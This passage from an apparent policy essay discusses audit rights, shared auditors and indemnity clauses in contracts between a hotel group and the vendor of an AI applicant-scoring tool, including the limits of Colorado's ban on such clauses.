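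An audit right does little for a buyer that never uses it. The hotel group might have to pay an expert more than it pays for the tool, and a vendor with hundreds of customers will not welcome a separate inspection by each one. Buyers could share the cost by appointing a single auditor, provided each buyer also received figures for its own applicants.

Indemnities can even make matters worse. If the vendor agrees to pay for any discrimination claim, the hotel group has less reason to find out what the score predicts, and if the group agrees to protect the vendor, the vendor has less reason to examine what it trained the model to predict. Colorado's ban on such clauses should preserve both parties' reasons to check, but it applies only to liability under the state's discrimination laws. A tool that rejects good receptionists of every background breaks none of those laws, and the hotel group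 can recover its losses from the vendor only if the contract says what the score was supposed to predict.
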